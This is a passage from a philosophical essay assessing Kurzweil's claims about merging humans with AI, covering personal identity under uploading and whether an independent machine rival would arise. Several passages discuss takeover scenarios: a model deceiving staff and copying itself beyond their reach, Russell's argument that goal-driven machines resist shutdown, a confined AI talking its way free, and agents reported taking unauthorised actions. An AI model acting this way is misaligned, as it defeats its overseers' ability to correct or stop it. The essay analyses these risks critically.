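| Theory | A copy beside a living original | Destructive scanning | Gradual replacement | Outside computing does most of the thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
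| Pattern | Both are you | You survive | You survive | Unclear, because the pattern has grown so much |
| Psychological, any cause | A tie, unless a further rule favours the original | You survive | You survive | You survive if your memories and character carry over |
| Psychological, same brain | Only the original is you | You die | You survive if the changing brain counts as one brain | You survive while that brain works |
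| Biological organism | Only the original is you | You die | You survive while your body lives | You survive while your body lives |
| Brain material | Only the original is you | You die | You die | You survive while your brain lasts |

Philosophers disagree about whether a person would survive uploading. Chalmers's *Mind Uploading* (2014), excerpted from his 2010 paper, cites a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, in which about 34 percent leaned towards a psychological theory of personal identity and 17 percent towards a biological one. Asked about a teletransporter that destroys a traveller and builds an exact duplicate out of new matter, 38 percent leaned towards calling this survival and 31 percent towards calling it death. When the survey's 2020 edition asked about uploading itself, a little over half chose death and about a quarter chose survival.

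### A copy beside a living original

Chalmers imagines that a scanner uploads Dave without harming him, which leaves a BioDave and a DigiDave. If Dave were identical to both, they would have to be identical to each other. But one may be happy while the other has a toothache, so they are two people. Most of us would let BioDave keep Dave's house and friends, presumably because we think he is Dave.

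Schneider uses a similar case against patternism. In Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, Jake Sullivan has an inoperable brain tumour and pays a company to copy his mind into an android. After the scan, he realises he is still the man with the tumour. He and the android have the same pattern, so the pattern can't be enough to make someone Jake. Schneider considers adding a requirement that a person follow a continuous path through space and time, as ordinary objects do. The android fails this test because Jake would have had to jump into its body. With that requirement, she points out in *Nautilus*, nobody can survive by uploading, and the process may kill the person.

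The philosopher Patrick Hopkins, himself a transhumanist, has a related complaint. According to The New Atlantis, he argues that people who expect to transfer themselves to a computer treat the mind as equivalent to a soul, although they claim to be materialists. A scanner sends only information to the computer.

Derek Parfit proposed a different response in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his thought experiment, surgeons transplant the two halves of a person's brain into two new bodies, and both transplants succeed. If only one had succeeded, we would say that the patient had survived. A second success can hardly make the result as bad as death, yet the patient cannot be identical to two people. Parfit concludes that what matters in survival is relation R, not identity. Relation R consists of direct psychological links, such as memories and intentions, and overlapping chains of those links.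 A person can have this relation to two successors at once. Chalmers extends the reasoning to uploading, which Parfit did not discuss, so that Dave survives as both BioDave and DigiDave.

If Parfit is right, the Kurzweil who wakes up beside his copy has much less to fear than he thinks. The copy will carry on everything except the few hours since the scan, and losing a few hours' memories is not usually a tragedy. Most people, including Kurzweil, find this very hard to accept. The original still expects to feel whatever is about to happen to him, however pleasant the copy's future is. A follower of Parfit can answer that this fear evolved long before anyone could be copied, so it is poor evidence about copying. Evolution may explain the fear, but that does not show that the fear is mistaken. Chalmers also raises the practical question of whether DigiDave has the same rights as BioDave if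 Dave survives as both.

### Destroying the original

Chalmers bases an argument against destructive uploading on the case of the two Daves. If DigiDave is not Dave while BioDave is alive, killing BioDave should not turn DigiDave into Dave.

One reply is that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them. On this view, Dave survives as BioDave while BioDave lives, and as DigiDave once BioDave is gone. But then Dave's survival in the computer depends on what happens to a body in another room, which many people will find hard to believe. Chalmers thinks Parfit's approach gives the optimist a better answer.

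More accurate scanning would not settle whether a person survives uploading, because even a flawless copy would leave the original person in existence. In 2001 Kurzweil argued that a copy would be good enough for any purpose if it differed from him no more than he changes in a minute. This is a sensible test of whether the copy is like him, but it does not establish that he would survive as the copy.

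### Chalmers's case for gradual uploading

Suppose that surgeons replace 1 percent of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do the same job. After 100 months, no biological brain is left. If Dave is the same person from each month to the next, then the fully electronic Dave is the original Dave. Anyone who denies this has to say that one of the monthly steps killed him. If the surgeons take smaller steps, they may have to say that replacing a single neuron can kill a person.

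But arguments built from many tiny steps can go wrong. Taking one grain from a heap of sand seems to leave a heap, but taking them all does not. Perhaps survival comes in degrees and Dave loses a little of himself each month. If each step preserved 99 percent of what was left of him, 100 steps would preserve only about 37 percent (0.99¹⁰⁰). Chalmers answers that natural changes in the brain would then be slowly killing everyone. He also argues that staying awake with an unbroken stream of consciousness would be a very strong reason to think Dave is still there. He calls gradual uploading the safest kind and is "reasonably confident" that people would survive it.

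His argument is hard to limit to slow replacement. If replacing the brain over 100 months is safe, doing it in a few hours should be too, and then in a few minutes. Eventually surgeons replace the whole brain at once, which looks very much like destroying Dave and installing a copy. Weber discusses a version of this argument by Keith Wiley and Randal Koene, who start by supposing that 1,000 neurons are replaced each second, so that the whole brain takes about 1,000 days. They conclude that either gradual replacement and scan-and-copy uploading both preserve the person or neither does.

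Weber replies that speed matters because an object that persists has to cause its own later states. A car survives if mechanics replace its parts over many years, but if they replace every part overnight, the owner has a new car. He gives the example of an object with 100 parts, where each new part takes three units of time to become established. If one part changes per unit of time, only three parts are still new at any moment, and the established parts contribute 97 percent of what causes the object's next state. At ten parts per unit, they contribute 70 percent, and if all the parts change at once, they contribute nothing.

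On this account, gradual replacement turns one brain into an electronic one, while scanning creates a second brain. The resulting electronic brains may be exactly alike but have different histories, like a restored painting and a perfect forgery. This is probably the best answer to Kurzweil's dilemma, because his two cases are equivalent only in their results, and identity may depend on how those results came about.

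But Weber's answer is incomplete, because nobody knows how long an artificial neuron would take to become an established part of a brain. Dave could safely have his brain replaced in an afternoon if a second is enough, but the same operation would kill him if it takes a month. Weber accepts that there may be borderline cases of survival, but that is harder to tolerate for oneself than for a car.

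The old puzzle of the ship of Theseus, whose owners replace its planks one by one, suggests a harder case. Suppose the surgeons keep every neuron they remove and later reassemble them into a working brain. Someone wakes up with Dave's memories and all his original neurons, while the electronic Dave has been going to work as usual. On Weber's account, the electronic Dave has the better claim to be Dave, though the man with the original neurons would probably disagree.

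### Schneider's warning about merging

In *Could You Merge With AI?*, Turner and Schneider (2020) imagine a product called Merge, sold in 2045, that takes five years to enlarge a customer's mind and move all its functions to the cloud. They argue that this process, which is close to what Kurzweil predicts, might end the customer's existence without anyone noticing.

They separate this risk from the risk of losing consciousness. Schneider thinks doctors could test whether a chip supports consciousness by putting it in a patient's brain and asking what had changed, although the test would miss a chip that impaired consciousness without changing the patient's reports. No similar experiment is available for identity, because a conscious successor who was someone else would still remember the customer's childhood and honestly report that Merge had worked.

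Uploaded people's reports that they had survived would therefore not prove that they had. Chalmers expects doubts about gradual uploading to seem faintly ridiculous once people's friends and relatives have been through it. He is probably right, but people would lose their doubts whether or not their friends had survived, so the change in opinion would not be evidence of survival.

Turner and Schneider recommend "metaphysical humility". They think that claims about surviving a radical enhancement need careful scrutiny, and that regulators should make sellers disclose the dispute over identity, as drug companies must disclose medical risks. This uncertainty is a good reason for a healthy person to wait, but a much weaker one for someone like Jake, who might lose only a few months of life by taking the chance. Schneider's requirement of a continuous path through space also does not rule out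 slow replacement inside the skull, because nothing jumps from one place to another.

### When most of the thinking happens elsewhere

The merger may not require surgeons to remove anything. In *This is your brain on neural implants*, Kurzweil expects people to keep replacing and adding parts until most of their thinking is in the cloud. If the part outside the brain starts with the same computing power as the brain and doubles every year, the brain will be doing about a thousandth of the computing after ten years. Biological theories of personal identity clearly imply that the person survives if they still have a healthy body and an intact brain.

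Psychological theories give a less certain answer. Turner and Schneider point out that a device can strengthen a person's links with the past, for example by storing the memories of someone with Alzheimer's disease. But some philosophers think that people also unify their lives by understanding them as a story. If software composes that story, it might weaken the person even if it preserves every memory.

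Enhancement also changes people, perhaps beyond recognition. In *The Future of the Mind*, Schneider asks at what point someone who keeps adding chips stops being the same person. Chalmers thinks that a person could survive even a complete overhaul if each stage were reasonably continuous with the one before. If someone keeps 80 percent of their direct psychological links each year, each year is closely linked to the last, but only about 1 percent of the original links remain after twenty years. Growing up is a little like this, since few adults remember much about being four, but enhancement could increase intelligence far more.

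The cloud raises a more specific problem, because data centres often move a running program by copying its state to another computer and deleting it from the old one. This is harmless for ordinary software, but if most of a person's mind ran there, each move would repeat the copying and destruction that Kurzweil said would be the end of him. On Weber's account, that part of the person would not survive the move, even if it had reached the cloud gradually. Engineers could avoid this by giving each person permanent hardware, but the person would then depend on those particular machines, and restoring a backup after an accident would only create a copy.

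### What premise 6 requires

Premise 6 is quite safe for people who keep a working brain and add to it. It is plausible for slow replacement inside the head if an electronic brain can be the continuation of a biological one. For the premise to hold for people who become software that operators copy and delete, Kurzweil has to accept that a copy can be the original person, or agree with Parfit that survival does not require identity. He has resisted both ideas whenever he has imagined himself as the man in the bed.

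Kurzweil calls the new intelligence human because it derives from people, but people can have descendants without surviving, as parents do when they die and leave children. If the people of the 2040s who remember our lives are new individuals, the merger will have replaced humanity much as Moravec expected robots to do, the main difference being that these successors would believe they were us.

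## The claim that no separate machine rival would exist

Even if people survive the merger, some machine intelligence might remain outside every human mind and be strong enough to oppose them. Kurzweil expects that this will not happen (premise 7). He never argues the point at length in one place, and the reasons he gives in different works support different claims.

### Three readings of "no rival"

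In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil predicts that by the end of the century nonbiological intelligence will be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than human intelligence. He answers people who find this alarming by saying that the new intelligence will derive from biological design, so civilization will remain human. By this argument, machines count as human because people made them.

In his 2005 book, Kurzweil writes that strong AI will be embedded in human bodies and brains and "will reflect our values because it will be us". He repeats the idea in his 2024 book, where he says that connecting the neocortex to the cloud will make AI an extension of people instead of a competitor.

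He also claims that any machine outside the merger will be too weak or too scattered to oppose people. Kurzweil (2014) points out in *Don't Fear Artificial Intelligence* that films often show one or two groups fighting over "the AI", whereas real AI is in one or two billion hands. In 2005, he made the related suggestion that a more intelligent AI would stop a pathological one.

Four cases help to separate these readings.

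| Case | Ancestry | Location | Power | Could people still be harmed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI trained on human writing acts against its operators | Human | Outside | Depends on its strength | Yes |
| Outside computing does 99.9 percent of a person's thinking | Human | Joined to a mind | No strong outsider | Yes, if the outside part has other aims |
| Some people refuse the interface | Human | Joined to other people's minds | The refusers are the weak outsiders | Yes |
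| A small merged group faces everyone else | Human | Joined to the group's minds | Everyone else is a weak outsider | Yes |

Every machine in the table is human by ancestry, so we can't use ancestry to tell which ones are safe. In the last two cases, there is no separate machine rival on any of the readings, but people could still lose everything to an opponent whose mind has been enlarged by machines.

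### From ancestry to safety

The argument from ancestry is reassuring only if the meaning of "human" shifts from origin to allegiance. Machines may be human in the sense that they come from human civilization, but it does not follow that they would be on our side. Being human does not guarantee that either, since people have always fought each other.

A machine that learned from people could still become their rival. Suppose a company trains a model on human books and websites and gives it a goal, and the model finds that it can reach the goal more reliably by deceiving the staff and copying itself to computers they cannot switch off. Its training gives it a closer connection to human culture than the machines Kurzweil expected, but people have written a great deal about deception. Thomas Ray argued in 2002 that human origins need not produce a familiar mind. They need not produce a sociable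 one either. According to *I Robot*, a press profile of Kurzweil, some of his fellow futurists expect superhuman computers to want nothing to do with us.

Kurzweil gives two reasons to think that machines descended from human civilization would be safe. One is that they will inherit the values of the society that builds them. In the 2005 book he therefore recommends promoting liberty, tolerance, and respect for knowledge and diversity now. Business Insider's *KURZWEIL*, a summary of his 2014 essay, describes a similar remedy, which combines a more peaceful society with safeguards built into the technology. This advice is sensible, since what people write and reward influences what AI systems learn. But a system can know what people value without sharing those values, and Kurzweil notes an apparent lack of consensus on what our values should be.

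Kurzweil also suggests relying on the market. He thinks that if each small advance has to win customers, technology will come to embody widely held human values. That should work for faults that customers notice and can avoid by buying something else. It works much less well for harm to other people, or for a fault that appears only once a system is too capable to stop. A few pages earlier, Kurzweil says that we cannot use trial and error to deal with existential risks, dangers that could end human civilization, and he counts unfriendly AI among them. He also cites the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that nobody can recall a self-improving AI, so its designers must get it right the first time. Markets improve products largely by trial and error, so they are not a suitable defence against unfriendly AI.

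The 2001 essay, then, moves from ancestry to reassurance with almost no support. The 2005 book supplies some, but not enough.

### A mind that is 99.9 percent machine

A better reason for optimism is that the AI would operate within a person's own mind. A person's memory or imagination is not normally a rival to that person, and if AI became part of someone's thinking in the same way, its interests might never separate from theirs.

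But being inside a brain does not guarantee this. Kurzweil himself describes how a government, an extremist group or a clever individual could put trillions of undetectable nanorobots into a population's water or food. The robots could then monitor and even control people's thoughts. An enemy would control these robots even though they were as close to human minds as any machine could be. He adds that attackers could take over robots already in the brain by hacking their software.

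In the 2024 book, Kurzweil expects the nonbiological parts of our minds to provide thousands of times more capacity than the biological parts; at a thousand times, they would provide about 99.9 percent of the total. Suppose the nonbiological part of a person's mind concludes that she should sign a contract, but the rest of her is reluctant. That part is plausibly an extension of her if she can understand the reasons and refuse, but her consent means very little if it can predict her objections and present the choice so that she always agrees.

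Kurzweil's own view of intelligence makes the second outcome more likely. He thinks no purely technical strategy can make strong AI safe, because a greater intelligence will always get around measures designed by a lesser one. In this case the lesser intelligence is the biological brain. The problem of controlling a superior machine has moved inside one person, and it is no easier to solve there. (He could reply that the outside part would grow up with her and learn her aims from the start. That may well help, but then her safety comes from how the outside part learns, and an unattached machine might learn in the same way.)

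Keeping the brain in charge also takes time. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps that must follow one another. A merged person does 999 of them on circuits ten million times faster than neurons, which is the ratio Kurzweil uses, and does the last in her brain. The slow step takes up nearly all the time:

speed of the merged person = 1 ÷ (0.001 + 0.999/10,000,000) ≈ 1,000 times an unaided brain

A machine that does all 1,000 steps itself is ten million times faster than an unaided brain and 10,000 times faster than the merged person. Real thinking does not divide so neatly into steps, and the brain may not need to approve every action. But the more the merged person leaves to the outside part to keep up with an independent machine, the less she controls what that part does.

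The location reading has two further problems. First, it has to cover every powerful machine, but in 2001 Kurzweil expected brain research to be used most often to build intelligent machines, not necessarily modelled on particular people. Some of these might be attached to brains, but he gives no reason why all would be. Second, the arrangement may be temporary. In the 2005 book, he says that the era of combined biological and nonbiological intelligence will eventually give way to a "postbiological" one, in which he can only hope that our values remain influential.

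### People who refuse the interface

In a 2001 talk, Kurzweil said that people who stay biological "really won't notice" the Singularity, except that machines will seem to be their "transcendent servants". He expects the enhanced to look after the unenhanced because the enhanced will revere their own biological origins and because the work will use only a trivial part of their mental capacity.

The small amount of thinking required shows that the enhanced could easily provide for everyone else, but not that they would want to. People also need land, energy and materials, and the enhanced might become less willing to provide these if they found other uses for them. As for reverence, the 2005 book's programme for containing the dangers of new technology opens with a remark by the astronomer Seth Shostak that we descend more or less from goldfish and did not kill them all. Perhaps, he adds,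 the AIs will feed us once a week. His joke is more accurate than the phrase "transcendent servants" because it puts people in the position of a goldfish, which can do nothing if its owner forgets to feed it.

Kurzweil's economics also makes refusing enhancement look harder than he suggests. In the 2001 essay he says giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies, and nations". When his company sold speech-recognition software, customers would pay perhaps a quarter of the current version's price for the previous version and would not take the one before that for free. Unenhanced workers might be in a similar position to the old software. They would depend entirely on other people's goodwill, and would probably notice this.

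### A small group that merges before everyone else

If Kurzweil's numbers in the 2024 book are right, a small group could become extremely powerful. With an interface that multiplied each user's capacity by 8,000, a million users would have as much capacity as eight billion unenhanced people. Kurzweil expects capacity to grow many millionfold by 2045. If it grew just one millionfold, 8,000 users would have as much as those eight billion. To be powerful, such a group would also need factories, energy and allies, but an advantage that large would help it get them.

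Kurzweil argues that technology spreads too widely for a small group to dominate. For example, the three main surviving makers of speech-recognition software stayed very close in quality. But other companies fell behind and went out of business, which is less reassuring if the competitors are people or countries. In the 2005 book he also credits fax machines, photocopiers and personal computers with helping to defeat the 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev. Those machines belonged to the people who used them, whereas someone who uses AI on a phone is usually sending requests to a company's data centre, and the company can change or withdraw the system. So a few organizations can control AI even if billions of people use it.

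Wide use also does not make the machines independent of one another. Because they are easy to copy, they can share skills, but a fault or hostile aim in one widely used system could also appear in every copy at once.

The Cato Institute's 2025 review of Kurzweil's latest book objects that he overlooks governments, which may use AI to surveil and censor their own people. But he wrote in 2005 that authorities would sometimes have a legitimate need to monitor the software running in people's bodies and brains. He called the potential for abuse obvious, but said only that society would need to balance preventing catastrophes with preserving privacy and liberty. He was more specific about government access to encrypted messages, which he wanted courts and legislatures to oversee. The same oversight would be reasonable for software in the brain, but it would be much weaker if officials had enhanced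 brains and judges did not.

### Kurzweil's concessions

Kurzweil does not present it as certain that no rival would exist. In the 2001 essay he says that progress will "literally get out of our control" and that people will lose the illusion of having a hand on the plug. He seems to mean unenhanced people, because he then imagines enhanced scientists who can keep up. But he also says that the chance to augment our intelligence does not "necessarily alleviate the concern" about superior machines, since some people want to stay unenhanced and still be the most intelligent beings around, which no interface could make possible.

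Kurzweil goes further in the 2005 book, where he says that unfriendly AI is a more serious existential risk than self-replicating nanorobots and that there can be no absolute protection against strong AI. He admits that his strategy of fostering good values is vague and "certainly not foolproof". In 2017 he told Fortune that AI was potentially an existential risk, though he thought technology had helped people more than it had hurt them. In the 2024 book he says that our survival is in question if we fail to meet the challenges ahead. That year Science Friday asked him whether AI needed checks to keep it from getting out of hand, or would take over. He answered "yes and no", called for more guidelines, and said that companies' fear of legal liability made them careful.

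According to the Cato Institute's review, the 2024 book divides the dangers of AI into deliberate misuse, goals that programmers specify badly, and harmful methods that the AI learns for itself. The last two would be puzzling if AI were simply us, because in both cases a machine does something that nobody wanted. On the most charitable interpretation, "it will be us" is what Kurzweil hopes for if things go well, so he cannot also use it as a reason to expect that they will.

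Kurzweil's plan to protect people with a more intelligent AI has a similar weakness. According to Time's summary of an essay he wrote on AI safety, an AI general enough to thwart an attack could also be used for offence. People would still need a reason to trust the AI defending them.

### What happens if each premise is false

The table takes the premises one at a time and assumes that the others hold as far as they can.

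| False premise | No-rival claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Computing keeps getting exponentially cheaper | Weakens | Strong machines arrive later, but only rich organizations can afford them |
| 2. Scanning reveals how the brain works | Weakens | Engineers can build AI without scans but will find it harder to connect to brains |
| 3. Brain research supplies the software | Weakens | Machines work in ways foreign to the brain, so more of them may stay outside it |
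| 4. An interface joins brains to machines | Falls | All machine intelligence stays outside human minds |
| 5. Nonbiological hardware can have a mind | Survives for people who keep their brains | A conscious person can direct an unconscious tool |
| 6. The enlarged person is the same person | Survives in name | There may be no rival, but the original people are gone |
| 7. Nothing outside the merger is strong enough to be a rival | Falls | This premise is the claim itself |

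The verdicts on premises 1 to 3 depend on there being other ways to build powerful AI. If brain research had been the only source of software, nobody could have built a rival once premise 3 failed. But engineers found another way to develop the software, and companies made up for slower progress in chips by buying more of them.

Premise 5 matters less than one might expect, because a machine can be dangerous without having experiences, just as a chess program can win without feeling anything. If premise 5 is false, however, uploading would replace people with unconscious machines that might act in the names of the dead for centuries, and it would be a mistake to call those machines "us".

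Even if premises 1 to 6 are all true, premise 7 does not follow. By 2045, billions of people could have working interfaces, remain conscious and still be themselves, and a company could still build another machine and connect it to nobody because it runs faster that way. Cheap computing and good software would make the machine possible, and the interfaces would not prevent it. To rule out a rival, Kurzweil would have to show that nobody will build such a machine, that merged people will always be strong enough to restrain it, or that it will not try to harm them.

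### Cheap computing without an interface

Kurzweil's conclusion is most at risk if premise 1 holds and premise 4 fails. In the 2001 talk, he estimated that machine intelligence had about a millionth of the capacity of all human brains and would overtake them around 2030. If it doubled every year after that, it would have about 1,000 times their capacity in 2040 and a million times in 2050. He uses this growth to argue that people will become mostly nonbiological. Without an interface, people's capacity would stay the same, and all of this growth would occur in machines separate from them.

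Slower progress would only delay this. If computing per dollar kept growing at the 49 percent a year that Epoch AI measured for chips, a constant budget would buy about 54 times as much computing after ten years and 2,900 times as much after twenty, while human brains would stay the same. Premise 1 does more than any other premise to make the merger seem worthwhile, but if the merger fails, people would be safer if premise 1 were false too.

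Kurzweil could reply that people would still have AI on their phones and computers. He often describes phones as a step towards the interface, and someone with a very good assistant might feel that it was part of her mind. But the assistant would be an extension of her only in a loose sense, because it would still be a separate system that did what she wanted only if its designers had managed to make it do so. Whether it became a rival would depend on how well they had controlled its aims, and the merger was supposed to make solving that problem unnecessary.

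## What follows if independent machines come before the interface

By Kurzweil's dates, people will live alongside human-level AI for years before they can connect their brains to it. He expects the AI in 2029, an interface in the 2030s, and a vastly larger neocortex around 2045, the year of the Singularity. The merger cannot protect anyone until an interface works, because all capable machines will be separate from human minds until then.

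### How long the gap could last

If the interface arrives in 2035, the gap lasts six years. It grows by a year for each year that AI comes early or the interface comes late. The last column of the table uses 2049, the latest year in the range Martins and colleagues gave for their nanorobots.

| Human-level AI arrives in | Gap if the first interface comes in 2035 | Gap until a vastly larger neocortex in 2045 | Gap if the interface comes in 2049 |
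|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8 years | 18 years | 22 years |
| 2029 | 6 years | 16 years | 20 years |
| 2035 | None | 10 years | 14 years |

In his 2024 interview with Science Friday, Kurzweil said that AI would probably arrive before 2029 but kept his 2045 date for the Singularity, which lengthens the gap he forecasts between the two.

Even a short gap could matter, because machines would keep improving during it. After six years, a fixed budget would buy 11 times as much computing at the rate Epoch AI measured, or 64 times as much if computing per dollar doubled every year, as Kurzweil assumes.

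The first working interface would not end the gap for most people. If 1,000 people had one in 2035 and the number of users doubled every year, it would reach half of a population of eight billion in 2057, 28 years after Kurzweil's date for AI. He expects the interface to catch on as phones did, since people who once saw no need for a phone now never go out without one, but phones did not have to be put in the brain.

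Kurzweil does have a good reason to expect the two dates to move together, because he thinks superhuman AI will help to build the interface. How much sooner the interface would arrive depends on how much of the work AI can speed up. Suppose that when AI arrives, the interface still needs 12 years of laboratory research and eight years of trials in people. If AI makes the research ten times faster but can't shorten the trials, the wait falls from 20 years to just over nine. Even if the research took no time, the trials would still take eight years.

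Kurzweil told Science Friday that Moderna used AI and simulated trials to choose its Covid vaccine from several billion possibilities in two days. The company then spent most of a year testing it in people before regulators authorised it. Kurzweil expects simulated biology to speed up medicine in general, but simulating how a brain adapts to an interface over several years would require knowledge of the brain that researchers don't yet have.

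### Why the machine is easier to build than the merger

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge thought that people might reach superhuman intelligence before machines did. He called this path "intelligence amplification" and thought it was probably much easier than AI, because engineers could build on minds that already work. He counted ordinary tools as amplification, so a scientist with a good computer was already an early example. He still listed amplification and AI separately in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005).

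Vinge proposed letting teams of people and computers play in chess tournaments. Organisers later did so, and in 2005 two amateurs with ordinary computers won an online event against teams that included grandmasters. This kind of amplification, which required no implants, outperformed AI alone for a few years. But chess programs kept improving and overtook the teams, and a human partner now adds little to the best programs.

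Vinge also expected a direct link to the brain to be difficult. He thought that a link carrying 100 bits a second would be very useful to stroke patients, and that a connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million. But he called adding a fast link alongside the brain's existing paths "vastly more intractable". He therefore suggested experiments on animal embryos, whose brains might develop around the electrodes. If people also needed electrodes implanted before birth, nobody alive today could merge with machines.

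The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that implants are unlikely to produce superintelligence before AI does. Brain surgery is risky, and a healthy person can get most of the benefits from a computer outside the body. Faster input would not help much, because the eye already delivers information faster than the rest of the brain can make sense of it. If each word carries ten bits, someone reading 250 words a minute takes in about 40 bits a second, a tiny fraction of Vinge's estimate for the optic nerve.

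Kurzweil could reply that he wants to give people more neocortex, not faster reading. The added part would then have to do some of the thinking, and Bostrom answers that a device able to do that would itself be an AI. Anyone who can build it can also run it on its own, without surgery, nanorobots or a way of translating between chips and neurons. The merger could come first only if machines needed something that only living brain tissue could supply, and recent progress in AI gives little sign of that.

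### The choices available during the gap

Chalmers sees four possibilities for people in a world with far more intelligent machines. They could go extinct. They could live apart from the machines, perhaps in separate virtual worlds, which he calls isolation. They could share a world with the machines as the less capable group, which he calls inferiority. Or they could enhance or upload their brains and become superintelligent themselves, which he calls integration. He prefers integration. He thinks isolation would mean turning away from progress, and inferiority would make human lives much less significant, even if the machines cared about human happiness above all else.

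If AI comes before the interface, people cannot integrate with it at first. They have to live through a period of isolation or inferiority, and avoid extinction, until they can. Chalmers suggests that the machines themselves might enhance people if their designers had made them value human enhancement. Kurzweil presents the merger as a reason not to fear superior machines, but in this scenario the machines must already be safe for the merger to happen.

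Isolation would also be hard to enforce. Vinge imagines a confined mind that thinks a million times faster than its keepers. One hour for them would be about 114 years for it, ample time to devise "helpful advice" that would incidentally set it free. Chalmers proposes running early AI systems inside virtual worlds, where their makers could slow down the clock. Slowing the clock would remove the machine's speed advantage, along with much of the reason for building it, and Vinge expects competitors to prefer machines with fewer restrictions.

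### Losing control without a takeover

*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) describes how people could lose control without any machine attacking them. Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, began to worry after meeting Kurzweil in 1998 and reading part of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* before it came out. He was most troubled by a passage Kurzweil quotes from Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people. Joy considered the bombings criminally insane but thought the passage had some merit.

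Kaczynski expects people to let machines make more and more decisions because the results are better, without machines seizing power or people deliberately handing it over. Eventually the decisions needed to run society become too complex for people to make, and turning the machines off would amount to suicide. Alternatively, a small elite keeps control of the machines and no longer needs anyone else's work.

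Joy found support for this in Hans Moravec's book *Robot*. Moravec compares people to the marsupials of South America. After a land bridge joined the continent to North America, slightly better adapted mammals from the north eliminated almost all of them within a few thousand years. In a completely free market, he argues, robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could not afford to live. But he adds that governments could tax the robots' output to support people in comfort, perhaps for a long time.

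Moravec's price argument depends on who owns the robots. If most people hold shares in the robot industries or receive some of the tax on them, their incomes rise along with the price of land. So the outcome depends on property law and taxation, which people can still decide. Kaczynski's argument about dependence is harder to answer, because a population that can't run its own economy may also be unable to enforce its own laws. Both arguments apply even if no machine is hostile, and both are strongest while nobody has an interface.

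### Machines that resist being stopped

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article adapted from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell explains why people may not be able to switch off a superintelligent machine. A machine with a fixed goal will fail to achieve it if someone turns the machine off, so it has a reason to prevent that, whatever the goal is and even if it has no fear of death. Russell compares the idea of simply switching it off to trying to beat AlphaGo, the program that defeated the world's best Go players, just by putting stones on the right squares.

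Greater intelligence would not correct a bad goal. A self-driving car that gets better at driving doesn't start refusing trips to addresses divisible by 17. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. The roboticist Rodney Brooks objects that a machine clever enough to subvert society would understand the problems it was causing. Russell agrees that it might understand them, but points out that it would have no reason to care if its designers had left them out of its goal.

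Russell's conclusion depends on the machine having a fixed goal. Developers do not give current AI systems a single fixed goal, and they train them to accept correction, so resistance is not inevitable. But developers also reward these systems for completing tasks, and a system that has learned to get around obstacles may treat its operators' restrictions as another obstacle.

In 2026, AI agents under test took unauthorised action against outside organisations. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, described one case in a report that August. Machines can therefore act independently of what their operators want, without an interface and before anyone agrees that they have reached human level, so the gap between independent machines and the interface may already have begun. The incidents are much weaker evidence of a lasting rival, which would need aims that outlasted the test, as well as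 computers, electricity and money that its developer could not cut off.

### Who controls a device in the brain

Kurzweil's question, "who is controlling the nanobots?", becomes more urgent if AI comes first, because machines able to break into computers will already exist when the first interfaces go on sale. An attack that reached one in 1,000 of four billion users would affect four million people.

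Someone who distrusts a phone can put it down, but a person who thinks partly with a compromised device might never become suspicious, because the device could affect the judgement needed to notice the problem. Kurzweil relies on being able to order the robots to leave, which is little help if an attacker has taken them over, since the order would have to pass through the same software. A switch that worked without the software would be safer, although the person might not want to use it if the attacker had altered their judgement.

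### Testing Kurzweil's safeguards

Kurzweil takes these dangers seriously. Joy reports that he gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through" and added that people had always accused him of being an optimist.

Kurzweil relies partly on wide access. In *One Half an Argument*, his reply to Jaron Lanier on Edge, he answers the worry that only the rich will benefit by saying that such technologies soon become almost free. If the price of an enhancement halved every year, it would fall from $1 million to $1,000 in about ten years. At the rate Epoch AI reports for computing, the same fall would take about 17 years, and medical procedures have no comparable trend. Early buyers could gain a large lead in that time. Wide use of AI gives people some protection against one misbehaving system, but only if their own systems are about as capable.

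Kurzweil also expects economic pressure to produce useful and safe systems. He points to companies' fear of liability, and he told Science Friday, without giving figures, that they put more effort into avoiding problems than into new developments. Liability works well when a company can pay for the harm it causes. If a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1 percent risk of a disaster that would cost the world $100 trillion, the expected harm is $1 trillion. But the company can lose only what it owns, so its expected loss is $10 billion. Joy cites a similar point about nanotechnology from David Forrest, who concluded that no developer could cover the cost of destroying the biosphere. Competition also rewards companies for letting machines work without waiting for human approval.

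Kurzweil also argues that defences grow with threats. He points to computer viruses, which have done far less damage than the benefits of the networks they spread through, and adds that people would respond much more seriously to self-replicating threats that could kill. The record since then is mixed. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack locked more than 200,000 computers around the world and disrupted British hospitals. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. Computer users can also recover from an attack by restoring their files, but that kind of recovery is no help against a threat that has to be stopped the first time.

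Joy thinks the defences themselves could be dangerous. Eric Drexler had proposed a kind of immune system to protect living things from runaway nanorobots, and Joy objected that it might attack the living things instead. An AI that guards against other AIs could also attack what it is meant to protect, because it would need wide access to computers and permission to act quickly. Limiting what it may do would reduce this risk but also weaken the defence.

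Joy's alternative is relinquishment, or giving up research into technologies that are too dangerous. His best example is the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. Kurzweil accepts relinquishment only for narrow cases, such as machines that can replicate in a natural environment. He argues that banning a whole field would drive it underground and leave the expertise to the least responsible people. The later history of biological weapons supports both men. Most countries joined the 1972 ban, but the Soviet Union secretly built a huge weapons programme after signing it. Joy recognised that relinquishment would need verification on an unprecedented scale.

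A narrow rule for AI might forbid systems that can copy themselves to computers outside their developer's control. This would fit Kurzweil's approach well and target an ability that a lasting rival would need. But developers would have to test for that ability reliably, and the rule would not cover a machine that could do harm without copying itself elsewhere.

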